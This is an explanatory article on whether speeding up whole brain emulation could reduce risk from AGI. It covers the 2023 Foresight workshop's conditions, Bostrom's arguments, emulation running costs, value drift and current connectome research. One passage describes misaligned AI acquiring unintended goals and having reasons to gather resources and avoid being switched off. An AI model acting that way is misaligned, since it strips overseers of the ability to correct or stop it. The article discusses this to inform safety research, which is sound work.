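# Conditions under which speeding up whole brain emulation would reduce the risk from AGI

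## What is whole brain emulation, and why speed it up for the sake of AI safety?

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposed technology for copying the workings of a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, work out how its circuits operate, and run a model of those circuits on a computer, with a virtual or robotic body attached. A good enough copy of a human brain would be a software mind that thinks as a person does. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, described the goal as one-to-one modelling of the brain's function and called it far beyond the capabilities of the time. Researchers have since made progress with worms, flies and young fish, but nobody has emulated a mouse, let alone a person.

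Some people want to speed up whole brain emulation because they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the cognitive work people do, and fear that its makers will not know how to make it safe. Software minds copied from people might be a safer kind of machine intelligence to have first, or at least to have when AGI arrives. Thirty invited researchers discussed the idea near Oxford in May 2023. According to the meeting's report, Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the strategy can work only if AGI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed emulation up significantly, and the speed-up brings no other risks or ethical concerns.

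### Recording, mapping and modelling a brain

The basic method of whole brain emulation is to take a particular brain, scan its structure in detail, and build a software model from the scan. This description comes from Anders Sandberg, the computational neuroscientist who wrote the 2014 paper above, and appears in *Can software suffer?* (2014), a news article on the ethics of emulation. The method requires three kinds of work, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes at length.

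Researchers first record neural activity while the animal is alive. They either make active neurons glow and film them through a microscope, or insert electrodes into the tissue and pick up the electrical signals directly. The non-invasive methods that hospitals use, fMRI and EEG, cannot resolve single neurons. Passive recording shows which neurons are active together but not which ones drive the others, so experimenters also switch chosen neurons on and off with light (optogenetics) and watch what changes elsewhere. Modellers use the recordings both to set the model's parameters and to test it.

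Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct the software's errors, a slow job called proofreading. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. The map is incomplete because electron microscopy shows very little about the molecules at a synapse, which help determine how strong the connection is.

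To turn the map into a running emulation, the modeller needs a functional model, which is a set of rules and parameters that describe how neurons respond to input and how their connections change. The rules can be crude (a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold) or can follow the ion channels in the cell membrane. Where recordings exist, the modeller adjusts the parameters until the model reproduces them. Where there are none, the modeller has to guess the parameters from anatomy, which leaves many of them undetermined. The modeller then tests whether the finished model predicts neural activity that wasn't used to fit it, and whether it behaves like the original animal when given a simulated or robotic body.

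### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish "emulation" from "simulation", two terms people often use interchangeably. The safety argument depends on this distinction. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes, whereas a brain emulation matches the brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail.

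They illustrate this with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce new entries that sound right. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to pin down the state of the brain that wrote it, so a great many different inner mechanisms would fit the same text.

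This matters for safety because proponents hope an emulation would keep acting like the original person in situations nobody has faced before, such as living as software or supervising a powerful AI. There is no assurance that a model that only imitates a person's outputs would do the same. If imitation were enough, scanning brains would be unnecessary, since language models already imitate human writing.

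The phrase "chosen level" leaves a loophole in the definition. Nobody yet knows which details a faithful copy needs. These may include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells) and the chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore set a minimum standard, which they call a minimal brain emulation. They score models on features including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, the capacity of connections to change, and time resolution. A model that meets the standard counts as a candidate but may still be a bad copy. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the original.

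### Misaligned AGI and the order of arrival

Developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour they like rather than by writing out its goals. They hope it acquires the goals they intended, and a system that acquires different ones is misaligned. Misalignment may be only a nuisance in a weak system, but it is more dangerous in one that can outplan people, because almost any long-term goal gives such a system a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Participants in the 2023 workshop named fears including human extinction, loss of agency, misuse, AI-driven totalitarian regimes, and suffering on a vast scale.

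One response is differential technology development, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends this approach in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that it matters when a technology appears, who builds it, and what else exists by then, even if people will eventually build every possible technology.

Bostrom also imagines a device that accelerates everything equally, and notes that it would change nothing except the dates. Similarly, a research programme that brings both emulation and AGI forward by ten years leaves their order unchanged and takes away ten years in which people could have prepared. The value of speeding up emulation therefore depends on how far it moves relative to AGI.

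### From the 2008 roadmap to the 2023 workshop

The modern discussion goes back to *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute known in the field as the roadmap. It gave mostly scientific, economic and personal reasons for pursuing emulation. Emulations would give neuroscientists something to experiment on, copyable brains could transform the economy, and individuals might get backup copies of themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom also listed AI among the fields that could find practical uses for the research, a prospect that later writers worried about.

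Six years later, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether people should promote emulation as a less risky route to machine intelligence. He argued that developing emulation first would not prevent AI, so the world would face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and later to AI. He thought the transition to AI would probably go better if emulations already existed, but found it very unclear whether the two transitions together would be safer than the transition to AI alone.

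He ended with a description of the person who should find the strategy most attractive. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, preserves its four parts. Such a person

- is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem, that is, keeping a highly capable AI to its makers' intentions;
- is not too worried about neuromorphic AI (AI that borrows the brain's mechanisms without copying any person's brain), about a world of many competing powers, or about the second transition;
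- expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time;
- wants superintelligence to come neither very early nor very late.

The summary omits the important word "default". Bostrom wrote about the *default* timing of the two technologies, meaning when each would arrive if nobody tried to speed it up. His strategist starts with two technologies that would arrive at nearly the same time, and changes which one comes first.

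Earlier discussions had assumed that emulation was a long way off and that the date of AGI was very uncertain. By 2023 many people expected AGI sooner, and the race looked less close. On its web page for the workshop (2023), Foresight Institute gives this as the reason for asking whether a push could make emulation arrive before AGI. Sandberg chaired the meeting with Allison Duettmann, who heads the institute, a non-profit that supports work on ambitious technologies. In his talk, he asked whether emulation and AI were a match made in heaven, a tortoise racing a hare, or a case of too little, too late. Participants voted on project proposals, and the top three received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, which suggests how young the effort was. A follow-up workshop took place in Berkeley the next year. On its page, *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024), the institute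 asks which approaches could safely advance "soon enough to matter", but does not repeat the list of conditions.

### The three conditions

On the workshop's web page, the viability of the strategy depends on

1. "AGI timelines not being ultra-short";
2. whether a concerted effort can speed up emulation "significantly";
3. whether "this speedup doesn't introduce other risks or ethical concerns".

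The later report changes the third item slightly, to *ensuring* that the acceleration brings no such risks, which makes it a task for whoever runs the programme rather than a factual question.

The workshop's list is shorter than Bostrom's and sets different conditions. Bostrom required the default arrival dates of emulation and AGI to be close, but the workshop allowed a wide gap if a big enough effort could close it. It replaced his specific worries about neuromorphic AI and competing powers with a general clause about risks. It also dropped his first requirement, deep pessimism about controlling AI. That requirement matters because someone who expects developers to solve the control problem in time has much less reason to pursue emulation first.

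"Ultra-short" is not defined as a specific number of years, and the participants did not share a number either. In an informal survey, their estimates of how likely AGI was within 2, 5, 10 and 20 years varied, though with a trend toward taking short timelines seriously. A number would not be enough by itself, because how short is too short depends on how long emulation will take. The required speed-up can be defined as the years emulation still needs divided by the years until AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that emulation needs 40 more years at the present pace. If AGI is 10 years away, the required speed-up is 4, and doubling the pace would deliver emulations a decade late. If AGI is 25 years away, the required speed-up is 1.6, and doubling the pace would deliver them five years early, though that may not leave them enough time to do something useful.

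So "significantly" should mean "by at least the required speed-up". But people disagree about how many more years emulation needs. At the workshop, Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, while the economist Robin Hanson suggested that an age of emulations could begin in the next century. Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI* says that there is no consensus on the best path, and that the funding and time each path would take are uncertain. The timeline also depends on what counts as success. One human emulation that runs at a hundredth of normal speed on a supercomputer would be a scientific triumph but of little use against a fast AGI. Jacob Cannell, another speaker, said that emulation must cost no more than AGI to be viable.

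The third condition makes sense only as a requirement that the push remove more risk than it adds, counting both the extra danger from AI and the harm to people, animals and emulations along the way. Read literally, it would require a project to avoid all such risks and harms, which none could do. The workshop's own report lists dilemmas about virtual laboratory animals, invasive procedures on humans, failed uploads, security holes that expose private thoughts, and the mistreatment of conscious emulations. It also raises the possibility that learning how human cognition works would speed up AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* goes further, claiming that nobody can reach full emulations without first producing partial ones that give AI researchers dangerous capabilities. A person who thinks it wrong to create a suffering mind for the benefit of others will not accept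 a net reduction in risk as sufficient, and will want some limits that no gain in safety can override.

The strategy also needs all three conditions to hold. If AGI comes too soon, emulations will arrive too late to influence it. If money and talent cannot speed emulation up enough, the two technologies will arrive in the same order as they would have anyway. If the push does more harm than good, the strategy fails even if the other two conditions hold. Someone who gives each condition a 70% chance, assuming that the ones before it hold, should give all three together about a 34% chance.

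They also affect one another. A larger push may speed up emulation more, but more of its results may also leak into AI research, which shortens AGI timelines. Progress toward AGI may also bring emulation closer, since machine learning has already transformed the tracing of neurons in brain images.

### The premise missing from the list

The three conditions don't cover whether emulations that arrived in time would lower the risk from AGI. The workshop's organisers assume this in the preamble, where they describe emulation as software intelligence that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". For the assumption to hold, emulations would have to be trustworthy, and their existence would have to change what happens with AGI. Even if they were trustworthy, a thousand emulated people might do nothing to stop a careless company from training a dangerous system. Bostrom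 doubted in 2014 that an emulation would reliably inherit its template's motives, or that human motives would be safe enough if it did, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* calls the safety case "weak". The assumption that emulations would lower the risk is effectively a fourth condition. If it is also given a 70% chance of holding, the chance of the whole strategy working falls to about 24%.

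## Would emulations that arrived in time make AGI safer?

Proponents have suggested four main uses for an emulation of a person completed before anyone had built a dangerous AGI: doing safety research, buying time for a leading project, turning a human mind into a superintelligence, and studying how human values work.

The most detailed criticism of these proposals is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong between January and April 2026. The news aggregator PulseAugur lists the author's username as djbinder in its entry *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds*. Anthropic's AI model Claude helped with the memo's text and estimates, and wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed cost calculations. Those calculations therefore need checking, but they start from published figures and most of the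 arithmetic is easy to redo.

### Four ways an emulation might help

The most common proposal is to copy people whom others have good reason to trust. For example, a team would scan a good AI safety researcher and run many copies faster than a biological brain. The copies would work out how to control advanced AI, or supervise AI systems directly, and AI companies would apply the results before building anything dangerous.

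*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk by Anna Salamon for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes how emulations could give a leading project more time to work on safety. Salamon notes that the United States was about four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead got emulations first and could run them a thousand times faster than people think, they would live through four thousand years before rivals caught up. They could use that time to design careful safety measures, so the project would no longer have to choose between being safe and being first. This works only if the project actually uses its lead for safety, and if no rival steals the technology or reaches AGI by another route in the meantime.

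A more ambitious plan starts with a faithful emulation and improves it a little at a time. After each change, the developers check that the emulation still has its old values, and they undo the change if it doesn't. If this works at every step, the result is a superintelligence whose values came from a person, and it can stop others from building a dangerous AI. Even *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that a finished human emulation could make itself smarter "and then somehow prevent AGI from killing everyone", though most of the difficulty is in working out how it would do that.

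The fourth plan requires less of the emulation. Scientists would experiment on it, as a working example of a mind with human values, to learn how a brain stores and applies those values. AI developers would then build these findings into ordinary AI systems.

For any of these plans to make sense, an emulation has to offer something that an ordinary AI system can't. In the memo, djbinder lists four candidates:

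1. an emulation is a specific person, with that person's expertise;
2. it has human values by construction;
3. its abilities have known limits;
4. people may trust it for social or political reasons.

The author dismisses the last two, leaving identity and values. Engineers could build limits into an AI more easily than they could get them by copying a brain, and biological people with AI tools could provide political legitimacy for much less money.

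### What one emulation would cost to run

The first two plans need many emulations or very fast ones, so they depend on the price of running a brain. The memo's calculation starts from a model analysed by Zanichelli and colleagues, in which software updates the whole brain 10,000 times for each second of brain time. Each update takes about 8 arithmetic operations per synapse, or 80,000 operations per synapse each second, and a human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. With a little extra for the 86 billion neurons, the total is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An H100, an Nvidia chip that forecasters often use as a unit of AI computing power, performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on this kind of work, so the arithmetic alone would occupy about 209,000 chips.

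In practice this simple method would need even more, because the chips would have to fetch the data for every synapse from memory at every step. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the synapse updates change nothing. djbinder estimates that updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it would make the whole simulation 10 to 50 times more efficient.

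The revised estimate also includes long-term plasticity, the lasting changes in connections by which a brain learns, which the original figure leaves out. Without plasticity, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, and nobody could use it as a researcher. Including it roughly doubles both the arithmetic and the data needed for each synapse.

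After these changes, memory determines how many chips are needed. The chips have to hold the state of every synapse, active or not, which takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), or about 44,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The memo's central estimate is about 20,000 chips because it assumes that modellers can delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after that. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, excluding the cost of the scan.

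| How the software treats synapses | What limits it | H100-class chips | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates all of them at every step (arithmetic only) | Arithmetic | 209,000 | $418,000 |
| Updates all of them at every step (with memory traffic) | Moving data | 400,000–1,000,000 | $0.8–2 million |
| Updates each one only when a signal arrives | Memory size | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Does the same, and drops many weak synapses | Memory size | 20,000 | $40,000 |
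| Does the same, and drops most synapses | Memory size | 10,000 | $20,000 |

The need to keep all the chips synchronized limits the emulation's speed. If 20,000 chips simulate the brain, each one holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to compute one step for them. At normal human speed, a step can take up to 100 microseconds. At 5 times human speed, it can take only 20, which leaves 9 for synapses and for sending signals between chips. At 10 times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which isn't enough even for the neurons. So djbinder puts the maximum at about 5 times human speed. Even that looks optimistic compared with the largest existing simulation, which in 2024 ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips at about 1/120th of real time.

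These figures make emulated labour very expensive. An hour of thought would cost between $8,000 (at 5 times human speed) and $40,000 (at human speed), compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them could run 50 emulations, which would cost about $17.5 billion a year and, at top speed, do as much thinking as 250 people. The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

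A defender of the first plan could object to the comparison with wages, because no employer can hire 250 copies of the world's best safety researcher at any price. Salamon adds that copies of one person might coordinate unusually well. These are advantages over ordinary staff, but they don't show that the copies would do better than thousands of AI systems that cost the same. By the time anyone can emulate a person, AI systems will probably be better at most kinds of research than they are now. Emulations are worth the extra cost only for work where it matters that a particular human does it. That might include deciding whether to trust an AI's safety research, but probably not running the experiments.

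### Why earlier writers expected much faster emulations

At 5 times human speed, Salamon's four-year lead would give each emulation 20 years of experience instead of 4,000. Twenty years of extra safety research would still be worth having, though each emulation would cost about $1.4 billion in computing over the four years. With a six-month lead, which may be more realistic in a close race, each emulation would get two and a half years. At 5 times human speed, emulation would be only one of several ways to gain time for safety research.

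Part of the difference comes from assumptions about hardware. Salamon's large speed-up depends on a huge hardware surplus, which she imagines building up as computers improve for years while the emulation software lags behind. The memo uses the chips and networks of the mid-2020s. This is a fair choice if emulation follows soon after an AGI that arrives in the next few years, but it is too pessimistic if emulation is decades away. If the price of computer memory halved every three years, for instance, $40,000 worth of memory would cost $625 after 18 years. Cheaper chips would also make AI systems cheaper, however, so emulations would become more competitive with human workers but not with AI.

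Making an emulation faster is harder than adding computing capacity. A project could spread the brain over more chips so that each computed fewer neurons, but the chips would still have to exchange signals at every step. At a hundred times human speed, each step would have to finish within one microsecond, about the time a message takes to cross the network and back. A thousandfold speed-up would need much faster connections or a model that takes fewer steps.

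That makes the level of detail the second big assumption. A model that needed only 1,000 steps per second of brain time would have ten times as long for each step, so it could run correspondingly faster. Nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy requires. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy on the related question of how much computing power is enough to match what the brain can do. He thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times as much, at less than 10%.

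If Carlsmith's lower figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s applied to emulations, they would be much cheaper to run, since about eight H100s could supply that for roughly $15 an hour. But he was estimating what it takes to perform tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software, which is much easier than copying a particular brain. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, too little to store a person's wiring directly. Just one byte per synapse would take 170,000 gigabytes, or more than 2,000 chips, at over $4,000 an hour.

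Distillation might get around this. Engineers would run the expensive emulation, record what it does, and train a much smaller neural network to do the same. djbinder thinks this could work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but doubts that it would capture how a person's beliefs change over months or years. The safety argument faces a worse problem, because a network that has only learned to match an emulation's outputs is a simulation again, with the weakness that scanning a brain was meant to avoid. Training the network on the activity inside the emulated brain as well as its behaviour would narrow the gap, but the project would still be giving up some faithfulness to save money.

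### Would the copy share the original's values?

Maria Avramidou of the University of Oxford said at Foresight Institute's second workshop that a successful emulation should have the values of a biological human, so nobody would need to specify them (Rao 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*).

Whether emulations would make AGI safer depends a lot on what counts as a "successful" emulation. *Superintelligence 27* includes Bostrom's point that copying someone's values may take higher fidelity than copying their ability to do useful work. A company that wants cheap labour could stop improving its emulations once they could do the job, well before they had the character of the person they were copied from.

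Research on drugs and genetics suggests some ways an emulation could go wrong. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling tolerates errors. The rules by which connections between neurons change seem more delicate. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and both benzodiazepines and lack of sleep interfere with forming memories. djbinder infers that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules would resemble somebody constantly on a drug, recognisably the same person but with different moods and habits of learning. Larger errors might produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

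The evidence is indirect, because drugs act on the whole brain in ways that modelling errors might not. But it suggests that an emulation with the right signalling and slightly wrong learning rules could pass a long interview with its oldest friends and then change over the following months. Safety research takes years, so testers would have to watch the emulation for about as long as they wanted to rely on it.

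Even if an emulation were a perfect copy, the original person's good record would be weaker evidence than usual of how it would behave, because nobody has ever been in its position. It would wake up without its old body, knowing that the scan had killed its original. It might live through five days for every day outside, work alongside copies of itself, and depend entirely on whoever controlled the computers. Human values aren't reassuring in general, either. When Salamon told her audience that emulations would have our values, she admitted that this has downsides and showed a picture of soldiers.

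Even if each emulation started out trustworthy, its values might gradually change, which is known as value drift. Individuals can change their minds over long stretches of subjective time. A population's values can also drift without any individual changing, because some emulations get copied more than others. If owners copy the emulations that work hardest and complain least, the population will soon consist mostly of hard workers who don't complain. Rao reports that Avramidou analysed this problem using evolutionary theory and argued that people could shape the emulations' environment so that selection favoured good outcomes. She also urged researchers to consider how people could benefit from emulations' incentives to copy themselves, sacrifice themselves or cooperate with humans. Salamon raised the related danger that if people could engineer job skills separately from the rest of a personality,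 competition might eliminate the rest.

Unlike a biological brain, an emulation can be saved and later restarted from the saved copy, which removes any drift since the save. The restarted emulation also loses everything it has learned since then, which is a drawback for a researcher on a long project. Salamon noted that "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep people's goals fixed. Restarting emulations would also raise serious moral objections if they were conscious.

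Operators could also test an emulation more thoroughly than they could test any person, by running the same saved copy through thousands of situations and giving it a role only where it had proved reliable. This is probably the best reply to doubts about trusting emulations, since nobody can test a human president or chief executive that way. djbinder answers that developers can test AI systems just as often, can already see more of what happens inside them, and will have spent far more effort on making them safe. Bostrom also thought that designers could make AI easy to understand, but that objection is weaker now that developers train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece.

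A faithful, unmodified copy of a person would probably be easier to predict than a newly trained AI of the same ability, because people have long experience with other people. The copy would only need to be more trustworthy than the AI that would otherwise do the job. This argument depends on the copy being faithful, and no one yet knows how to confirm that.

### Why a generic emulation can't be a trusted individual

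All of this assumes a person-specific emulation, one that preserves an individual's memories and character. A generic emulation, assembled from data on many brains, would be much less useful for the first plan. Colleagues trust a particular researcher because they have watched her for years, seen her admit mistakes and turn down money, and learned what she is good at. A generic emulation has no such history for them to judge it by.

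It would have no expertise either. What a person has learned is stored largely in the pattern and strength of their neural connections, which differ from brain to brain. Combining data from a hundred mathematicians would give a modeller, at best, a brain with typical human wiring but no education. Somebody would have to raise and teach it, and would discover its character only as it developed.

The two kinds of emulation may arrive at different times. djbinder interprets the best-known current forecast for human emulation as describing a generic brain with frozen connections, which can't learn. If that is right, the emulation being forecast could not do safety research, and one that could serve as a trusted colleague would come later.

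Low-fidelity emulation, which trains a model on recordings of brain activity and behaviour instead of mapping all the wiring, has a similar weakness. Participants in the 2024 workshop hoped it would produce a human-like AI sooner. According to Rao's report, they also listed the risk that the recordings would miss some relevant situations and leave the model unreliable in new ones, a problem safety researchers already have with ordinary AI.

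### Improving an emulation, or only studying one

The third plan, to turn an emulation into a superintelligence, makes the problem of trust harder. Nobody designed the brain in neat parts that an engineer could upgrade, and Salamon compares it to tangled computer code. Developers could still proceed by trial and error, making random variations and copying the ones that think better. But most random changes would do damage, so the process would create many broken minds. It would also favour participants who didn't mind this. Salamon warns that once people start editing brains, the results could become "inhuman fast".

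If small chemical changes can alter somebody's personality, a change big enough to make them much more intelligent could alter it a great deal. djbinder expects the effects to be harder to check in an edited brain than in an AI whose structure engineers control. The developers would also have to work slowly, while anybody building ordinary AI could work fast, so the plan seems to require a worldwide halt to AI development. A more cautious version would stop enhancing the emulations when they were only somewhat more intelligent than people and set them to work on AI safety. Their personalities would change less, but this is the first plan with better researchers, and the halt would still have to last until they finished.

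Studying an emulation as a specimen avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require high speed or many copies. A thousand hours of running time would cost about $40 million, which a large research programme could afford. One person's values might not be representative, so scientists might want several emulations, in which case they would have to find more volunteers willing to die in the scan.

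One objection to this plan is that there are cheaper sources of information about human values. Language models have absorbed an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong, and researchers can question living people without a fatal brain scan. djbinder adds that if neuroscience does reveal how the brain forms values, it will probably do so long before anyone completes an emulation. Still, an emulation would allow experiments that these sources don't. Scientists could put one emulated person through the same moral dilemma a hundred times, altering one circuit each time, to see which changes affected the decision. But language models can already report human values fairly well, and it is not obvious that a description of the circuits would help developers make an AI act on those values. Of the four plans, this one is the most affordable and has the least certain benefit.

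### Emulation first still leaves AGI to come

Salamon calls a world with emulations unstable, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster. Such a world either eventually reaches AGI or somehow stops the research for good. Reaching AGI would be the second of Bostrom's two transitions.

He gave several reasons to expect this transition to go better than a direct one, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises. Emulations would already be numerous and fast, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them. The AI should also be easier to control if the minds in charge are closer to it in ability. The group that led in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference from rivals. Salamon adds that emulations would speed up along with their computers, so AI experiments would not keep getting faster from the point of view of the emulations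 supervising them.

Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe if the world goes directly to AGI, *e* the chance that the transition to emulations causes one, and *a* the chance that AGI causes one later, in a world that already has emulations. Developing emulations first carries a total risk of *e* + (1 − *e*)*a*, which is smaller than *d* only if *e* is less than (*d* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). Suppose AGI carries a 20% risk if developed directly and a 12% risk if developed after emulations. Developing emulations first then reduces the total risk only if the transition to emulations has less than about a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe.

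Running costs affect this calculation because Bostrom's reasons depend on emulations being plentiful and fast. If the world can afford only a few dozen of them at 5 times human speed, they will hardly narrow the gap between people and a powerful AI, and *a* will be almost as large as *d*. If *d* is 20% and *a* is 19%, the first transition is worth going through only if its risk, *e*, is less than about 1.2%. Expensive emulations would disrupt society less than cheap ones, which also lowers *e*, but they would give little protection against AGI.

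Some people who have compared the routes favour emulation. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) compared emulation with AGI built from scratch and AGI based loosely on the brain, and thought it would be good for emulation to come before AGI built from scratch. Salamon also judged that the world's chances were probably better with emulations, though she was much less sure that anyone could make them come first. Supporters add that a society with digital people would have its own reasons to guard large computers, since a stolen copy could be enslaved or tortured, and that these defences would also help against a rogue AI. Ordinary digital citizens would bring this benefit as much as brilliant researchers would, but it too requires emulations to be common enough for society to reorganise around them.

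A partly controlled AGI might also come first and help create emulations, which would then build a more advanced AGI safely, as Salamon mentions. The memo's most favourable case is similar. In it, AI has become powerful enough to help with the science, governments have recognised the danger and halted further development, and the halt lasts long enough for emulations to do something useful. It would then matter less that emulations are slower and cost more than AI, because no one would be allowed to race ahead of them. But djbinder gives only a 10% chance that copies of trusted people would provide a safety benefit that isn't available more cheaply. Someone who accepts that figure, and gives each of the workshop's three conditions a 70% chance, should give the whole strategy about a 3% chance of working.

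## How close is whole brain emulation today?

No one has emulated the brain of any animal, not even that of a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers do have complete wiring diagrams for worms and fruit flies, recordings of most of the brain in young fish, and models that reproduce a few behaviours of each animal. For mice and people they have much less. The table shows their progress on the five species that Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed in 2025, with newer results where they exist. The third column gives the number of neurons that researchers can record individually in one experiment.

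| Species | Neurons | Recorded at once | Wiring mapped | Most complete models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About half | Whole nervous system, in several animals | Nervous system in a virtual body that crawls |
| Zebrafish larva | About 140,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain, proofreading unfinished | Circuits for some eye and swimming movements |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands | Brain and nerve cord, in both sexes | Whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
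| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | Single brain regions |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples, in patients | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

Most large recordings of brain activity use calcium imaging, in which active neurons glow under a microscope. The microscope usually takes 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to record the individual electrical pulses, or spikes, that many neurons use to communicate. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from 90% of the neurons in any animal.

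### Worms and young fish

There is still no working emulation of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which ought to be the easiest case, although biologists published its first connectome in 1986 after 15 years of work. Critics of emulation often ask why. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), answers that worms are harder to record than their size suggests. A crawling worm's head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. One of the better data sets covers about 60 moving worms, each filmed for 16 minutes at 1.7 frames a second, with about 150 neurons visible. Each film covers less than a thousandth of the worm's life, which lasts about two weeks.

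Another problem is that even a perfect wiring diagram of a worm leaves out some of the paths its neurons use to communicate. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a team switched on worm neurons with light and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that nobody could have predicted from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

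Worm models have improved anyway. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, made a virtual worm crawl, but signals passed only from its neurons to its body. BAAIWorm, from 2024, also sends signals from the body back to the neurons, and it moves in a realistic zigzag. Both are far from reproducing everything a real worm does, such as learning to avoid smells it associates with harm.

Zebrafish larvae are nearly transparent, so a microscope can film most of the brain at once. Researchers at Harvard, Google and Janelia Research Campus, a biology institute in Virginia, filmed one larva while they projected moving patterns around it. The recording covers more than 70,000 neurons and lasts nearly two hours, according to Google's *How we built one of the most ambitious datasets*. The team then sliced and imaged the same fish's brain. Using the same fish matters because modellers usually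 have to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity, and no two brains are wired identically.

Schons expected the connectome of this fish to be ready in 2026. So far, researchers have a usable draft. Janelia's project page, *Fish Fire&Wire*, describes a map of about 140,000 neurons that takes about 35 person-years in total to proofread. The team planned to release a relatively complete draft by the end of July 2026. Other laboratories can ask for interim versions but may not submit papers that use them until December 2027. Chen's conference abstract, *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* (2026), reports that the team can already compare activity with wiring for most of the brain's neurons.

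The zebrafish larva is the best vertebrate candidate for a first emulation. Harvard and Google have released images of a second zebrafish larva, Fish1, with 187,053 cell bodies, and outside researchers can help proofread them. *Whole-Brain Co-Mapping of Gene Expression and Neuronal Activity* (Legorreta, Fleishman and Hesselink, 2026) combines recordings of behaving zebrafish with measurements of which genes were active in individual cells. Gene activity is some of the molecular information that electron microscopy misses.

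### Flies, mice and people

The best maps of a complicated animal come from the fruit fly. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. It left out the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord, which moves the legs and wings. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of the brain and nerve cord together. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the team found that local circuits near the moving body parts control many behaviours, with no single command centre in the brain. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the male equivalent on 3 September, and WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* gives its size as 166,700 neurons.

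Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the FlyWire map into a working model in 2024. Each neuron in the model follows a crude rule: it adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. The map determines which neurons receive its signal and how strongly, and its predicted chemical transmitter determines whether the signal excites or inhibits them. When the researchers stimulated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, at rates that roughly matched recordings from real flies. They did the same for grooming. These results are impressive for a model that relies on a wiring diagram and one simple rule for every neuron. But most of the virtual brain stayed silent during the tests, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

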